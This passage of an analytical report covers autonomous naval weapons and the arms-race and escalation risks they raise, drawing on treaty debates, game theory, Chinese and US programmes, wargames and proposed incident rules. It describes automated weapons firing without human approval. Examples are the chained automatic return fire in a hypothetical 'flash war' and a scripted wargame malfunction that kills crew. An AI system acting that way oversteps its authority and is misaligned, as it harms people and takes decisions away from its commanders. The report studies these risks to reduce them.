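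Far more states support new rules. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the November conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement that all the others want.

Treaty supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They would probably get stronger rules, perhaps including limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate, but the United States, Russia and China could decline to join. The treaty would then not directly bind the navies most likely to fight a peer, though it might gradually influence customary law, as the 1907 convention on mines did.

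## Do rival navies push each other toward autonomy, and does that raise the risk of war?

The navies most likely to fight a peer could decline to join any treaty on autonomous weapons, which leaves each of them guessing how far the others will go. Many strategists think this uncertainty will push even a reluctant navy to take people out of the decision to fire. Their argument has five steps:

1. Machines can find targets, decide and fire faster than people can.
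2. In a missile battle, the side that decides faster has a large advantage.
3. A navy can't be sure that its rival will keep people in the loop.
4. If the rival removes them and the navy doesn't, the navy may lose its fleet.
5. Each navy therefore prepares to remove people, and treats the other's preparations as proof that it was right to do so.

A 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, predicts an "overwhelming advantage" for the side that fields many autonomous systems and makes decisions at machine speed. It also says that stopping countries from using these systems will be extremely difficult.

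### Why both sides might automate against their wishes

Suppose two navies both consider automated attacks dangerous and would rather keep people in the loop. The invented scores in the table show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | Rival keeps people in the loop | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Navy keeps people in the loop | 10 | 0 |
| Navy removes them | 8 | 5 |

If the navy were certain that its rival would keep people in targeting decisions, it would keep them too. If it thinks the chance of that is below about 71 percent, it does better on average by removing them. If being the slower side would be catastrophic, scoring −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 93 percent. The rival faces the same choice, so two navies that both want restraint can still both remove people and score 5 each, when they would have scored 10 each by keeping them.

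Reassurance can help here because it makes each side more confident that the other will show restraint. It would not help if a navy valued a one-sided advantage more than mutual restraint. If automating alone scored 12 instead of 8, for example, a navy would do better by removing people whatever its rival did.

Confidence is hard to build because autonomy depends largely on software and settings. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A destroyer, for example, looks the same from outside whether its combat system waits for approval or fires automatically. Navies can also build an automatic mode and leave it off until they need it. Leaving it off reduces accidents in peacetime, but both sides might switch it on during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

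The weakest premise is that faster decisions always bring a large advantage. Speed does help a ship under missile attack a great deal, but most advanced navies already automate that defence. In a long-range attack, deciding a few minutes sooner often gains nothing, and a fast decision based on a false track is worse than a slow one.

Jamming provides a better reason to automate. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, adapted a tabletop game about land combat and found that remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses an opponent could exploit. The game is only indirect evidence about ships, but an uncrewed vessel that depends on a radio link has a similar problem. A rival with jammers therefore creates pressure to automate even if it has no autonomous weapons, and that pressure would remain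 if both sides promised to decide slowly and kept their word.

### What China says and what it has built

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" warfare to mean war in which AI and uncrewed systems play a central part. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. These writings show that Chinese strategists take the competitive argument seriously, but scholars' forecasts don't show what the navy has been ordered to do.

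Official Chinese statements, however, support human control. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He also criticised countries that use a lead in AI to pursue military dominance. China has an obvious interest in restraining a rival that it describes as ahead. Jiang also did not explain whether a person must approve each attack, so a weapon that attacks automatically under human supervision could satisfy his wording.

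Outsiders can observe China's uncrewed vessels more easily than the software that controls them. China displayed a 500-tonne uncrewed combat ship at an air show in 2024 and large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in 2025. The most direct evidence of autonomous attack is a 2010 trial described in a paper by researchers at Harbin Engineering University, which the *South China Morning Post* reported on in 2021. In the trial, an uncrewed submarine found a dummy submarine and fired an unarmed torpedo at it without human guidance. A trial against one cooperative target does not show that the Chinese navy has fielded such a weapon.

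The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 study by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, which documents Chinese work on AI for managing warships, assessing threats and directing uncrewed strikes. The center concludes that Beijing is building these capabilities while declining to define their limits. That seems fair, though Chinese secrecy makes it hard to tell whether Beijing has set limits that it hasn't published.

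Chinese researchers are also studying the American weapons their navy might face. RUSI's *The Humble Brag* discusses a Chinese simulation, reported in January 2025, in which American LRASM missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. A navy that expects such an attack has good reason to automate its defences, whether or not it wants to automate its own attacks.

China's political system could make its leaders either more or less willing to adopt autonomous weapons. Horowitz argues that autocratic leaders may dislike delegating force to machines because they want to keep control, but may also prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey.

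### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is not yet a working headquarters, but a team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing it. In a memo of 30 November, they aimed to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

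A new combatant command needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has. Ryan (2026) reports in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command would have its own staff, budget and buying authority but would support regional commands such as Pacific Command. The regional commanders would presumably still direct any naval battle.

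The project's stated aims are mostly to buy and adapt drones quickly. In an October letter to industry, quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, West and Strasiser wrote of "adapting at the edge faster than adversaries". In a November memo, they added the goal of "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones. An American unit could do both with remotely piloted drones and a person approving every shot. So the new command is strong evidence of a race to field uncrewed systems, but much weaker evidence of a race to remove people from decisions.

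The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a motive much like Replicator's: to offset China's rate of military production with cheap uncrewed systems. The Belfer Center warns of a security dilemma, in which each side arms for its own safety and so alarms the other. It thinks an arms race in these weapons could favour China, which has lower production costs and a stronger commercial drone industry. If so, the United States might rely more heavily on better software, where it hopes to keep a lead.

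The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, which is already enough for a rival to notice. China's state news agency, Xinhua, included the figure in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), its same-day report on Hegseth's speech.

### How a mistake could start or widen a war

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something a state did not mean to do, such as a missile launch caused by a fault. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that crosses a line the state did not know about. Autonomous weapons could contribute to both.

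People misread each other's movements even when machines aren't involved. In a simulation described in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), the Chinese side moved nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them, but the American side took this as a show of resolve. China then sent missile submarines into the Bohai Sea as a deliberate signal, but the Americans never detected them.

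An uncrewed boat makes such judgements harder. Suppose one turns towards a destroyer at 35 knots from a nautical mile away. It may be avoiding a fishing boat, following a faulty instruction or carrying explosives. The captain has less than two minutes to decide, and nobody is aboard the boat to answer the radio. If the captain sinks it, even its owner may not know whether it behaved as intended.

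Automatic responses could then trigger one another. The boat's software detects the destroyer's fire-control radar and starts jamming it. The destroyer's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack, and its automatic mode fires. A nearby enemy ship detects the launch and fires back. Each program has followed its rules, and a battle has started without anyone choosing it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for this kind of worry.

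Distance limits how quickly a flash war could spread at sea. If two fleets are 300 kilometres apart and fire subsonic missiles, each salvo takes about 20 minutes to arrive, which gives commanders some time to stop a second one. In a crowded strait, ships may be only 10 nautical miles apart, and a missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers that distance in about 19 seconds. The danger is therefore greatest where rival ships watch each other at close range before a war, as they do around Taiwan.

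Better automation could also encourage a deliberate first strike. A fleet that trusts its software to find the enemy and stop its counterattack has less to fear from shooting first. Its rival knows this, and so has more reason to shoot even earlier. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "premium on haste".

A third country or group might also try to start a fight. Horowitz and colleagues describe a hacker who takes over one side's autonomous weapon and attacks the other side with it. This is more speculative than a collision or a misread turn, because the hacker would have to get into a military system and stay hidden. But a fast-moving crisis would leave little time to find out who was responsible.

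### Horowitz's argument about speed

Horowitz's argument is mainly about political leaders, who need more time to decide than a ship's crew. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises his point that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. If machines make conventional war faster, leaders may fear losing before they can decide what to do. To avoid this, they might authorise officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. Either step would make a false warning more likely to start a nuclear war.

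Horowitz also gives the opposing case. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Software that processes a warning faster could give them more time to think. He expects a country's choices to depend heavily on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability. A country has little reason to take risks with automation if it is sure its nuclear weapons would survive, but much more if it fears losing them.

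He stresses that there is not yet good evidence to settle the question. His account is persuasive about nuclear weapons, but a surface fleet has no equally secure reserve, since one salvo can destroy its missiles before the fleet fires them. Hidden submarines and widely scattered launchers could provide a similar reserve. If uncrewed vessels made it impossible to disarm a fleet in one blow, they would reduce the pressure to shoot first, even though they might also cause more small incidents.

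In Horowitz's view, the riskiest period comes when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system but its software is still unreliable.

### The search for missile submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are a large part of several countries' second-strike capability. If cheap uncrewed vessels could follow all of these submarines, those countries might feel pressure to use the missiles before losing them.

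Horowitz and colleagues think this fear is exaggerated. Small underwater craft have short-range sensors, limited batteries and poor communications. An attacker would also have to track each missile submarine until a weapon arrived, and destroy all of them at almost the same time. If it had a 90 percent chance of tracking each of six submarines, independently of the others, it would have only a 53 percent chance of tracking all six, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

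Chinese submarines must go through narrow passages to bring the whole United States within missile range, and these passages are easier to watch. But China also has mobile missiles on land that can reach the same targets, so losing its submarines would not disarm it.

The engineering argument is strong, but a government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed might still put its forces on higher alert. A simpler danger is that, in a conventional war, an autonomous mine meant for attack submarines could sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles instead, and the other side might mistake this for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

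### Are uncrewed losses easier to absorb?

In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found that argument much harder to make if a crew had died. This is good evidence that leaders can accept the loss of an uncrewed craft without striking back, though it is only one decision by one president.

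The same restraint may encourage attacks. An officer who expects no retaliation for sinking an uncrewed boat may be more willing to sink one to send a message. Uncrewed vessels could therefore make clashes more frequent but each one less likely to escalate.

### RAND's wargame

RAND explored these questions in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The scenario was a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. China left more decisions to machines but still had many people on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent more machines into danger.

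The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article recounts the main events:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. It had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. American and Japanese warships exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences fully automatic. China only watched.
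3. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
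7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleet, which took some damage and casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. In its account, though, misunderstanding and the absence of crews on the targets seem more important than speed. China could sink a cargo ship and shoot down aircraft without killing anyone, and may not have realised how close it was to provoking a lethal response. The fully automatic missile defences provoked no response, though they might look like the most alarming step.

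RAND researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when those roles are reversed. But the first arrangement, used by the United States and Japan, also let China choose when to escalate. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better, presumably because an attacker knows that killing a crew invites retaliation. A navy that replaces crews with machines may therefore lose fewer people in an attack but make its rivals more willing to attack.

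RAND describes the study as exploratory, and it should carry only modest weight because people imagined how future machines would behave, and other players might have made different decisions. The game is more useful for identifying possible misunderstandings than for estimating how likely they are.

Newer war games have given mixed results on whether AI makes a crisis worse. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an American team using AI was more cautious than a human-led team in a crisis over Taiwan. China invaded when it faced the team using AI and backed down when it faced the more aggressive human-led team. There were so few runs that the difference could be due to the players, but the result suggests that caution does not always prevent war.

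*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a participant's account of a war game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. Its players acted as senior Chinese generals. In the scenario, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing some of those aboard, and the two countries came to the brink of war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game tested how people respond to such an accident, not how often one would happen.

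### Rules for uncrewed vessels

Rivals can lower these risks without banning any weapons. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

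He proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which countries would share information about those they deploy. For uncrewed vessels, the most useful rules would cover behaviour that others can see. Such rules could require the vessels to keep a minimum distance from crewed warships, display a signal that nobody is aboard, and broadcast contact details for the command responsible. A distance rule is especially important for explosive boats, because the boat itself is the weapon and has no gun to point away.

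Such rules are much easier to check than a promise to keep people in the loop, because no one has to inspect software. Horowitz notes that they would work best in peacetime, since warships at war try to hide. Countries may also refuse to share information that reveals what their systems can do or helps a rival improve its own.

A hotline could help an officer explain that a vessel had malfunctioned, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A malfunction would also leave less time for notice than a planned event, and even notice of planned events can be contentious. In August 2026, the United States complained that China had given some countries at most two hours' notice of a submarine missile test and had not notified all the countries concerned. China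 called the criticism groundless, according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026).

Rivals can still agree on narrow points when both would suffer from an accident. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side gave up much by agreeing, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

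The most valuable limit may be on automatic return fire. A navy could let software shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any attack on the ship or aircraft that launched them. This would stop the chain of automatic responses before it begins to kill people, without slowing the ship's defences.

The rule has a military disadvantage, because a ship that waits to fire back may lose its own missiles when it is hit. A captain who already has a target can take ten seconds to approve return fire with 86 seconds' warning of a subsonic missile, but may not have time with 26 seconds' warning. However, a ship that detects a missile at the horizon often doesn't know where the launcher is, so automatic return fire could easily hit something else. Outside open war, the disadvantage is small enough that a navy can adopt the rule without trusting its rival to do the same.
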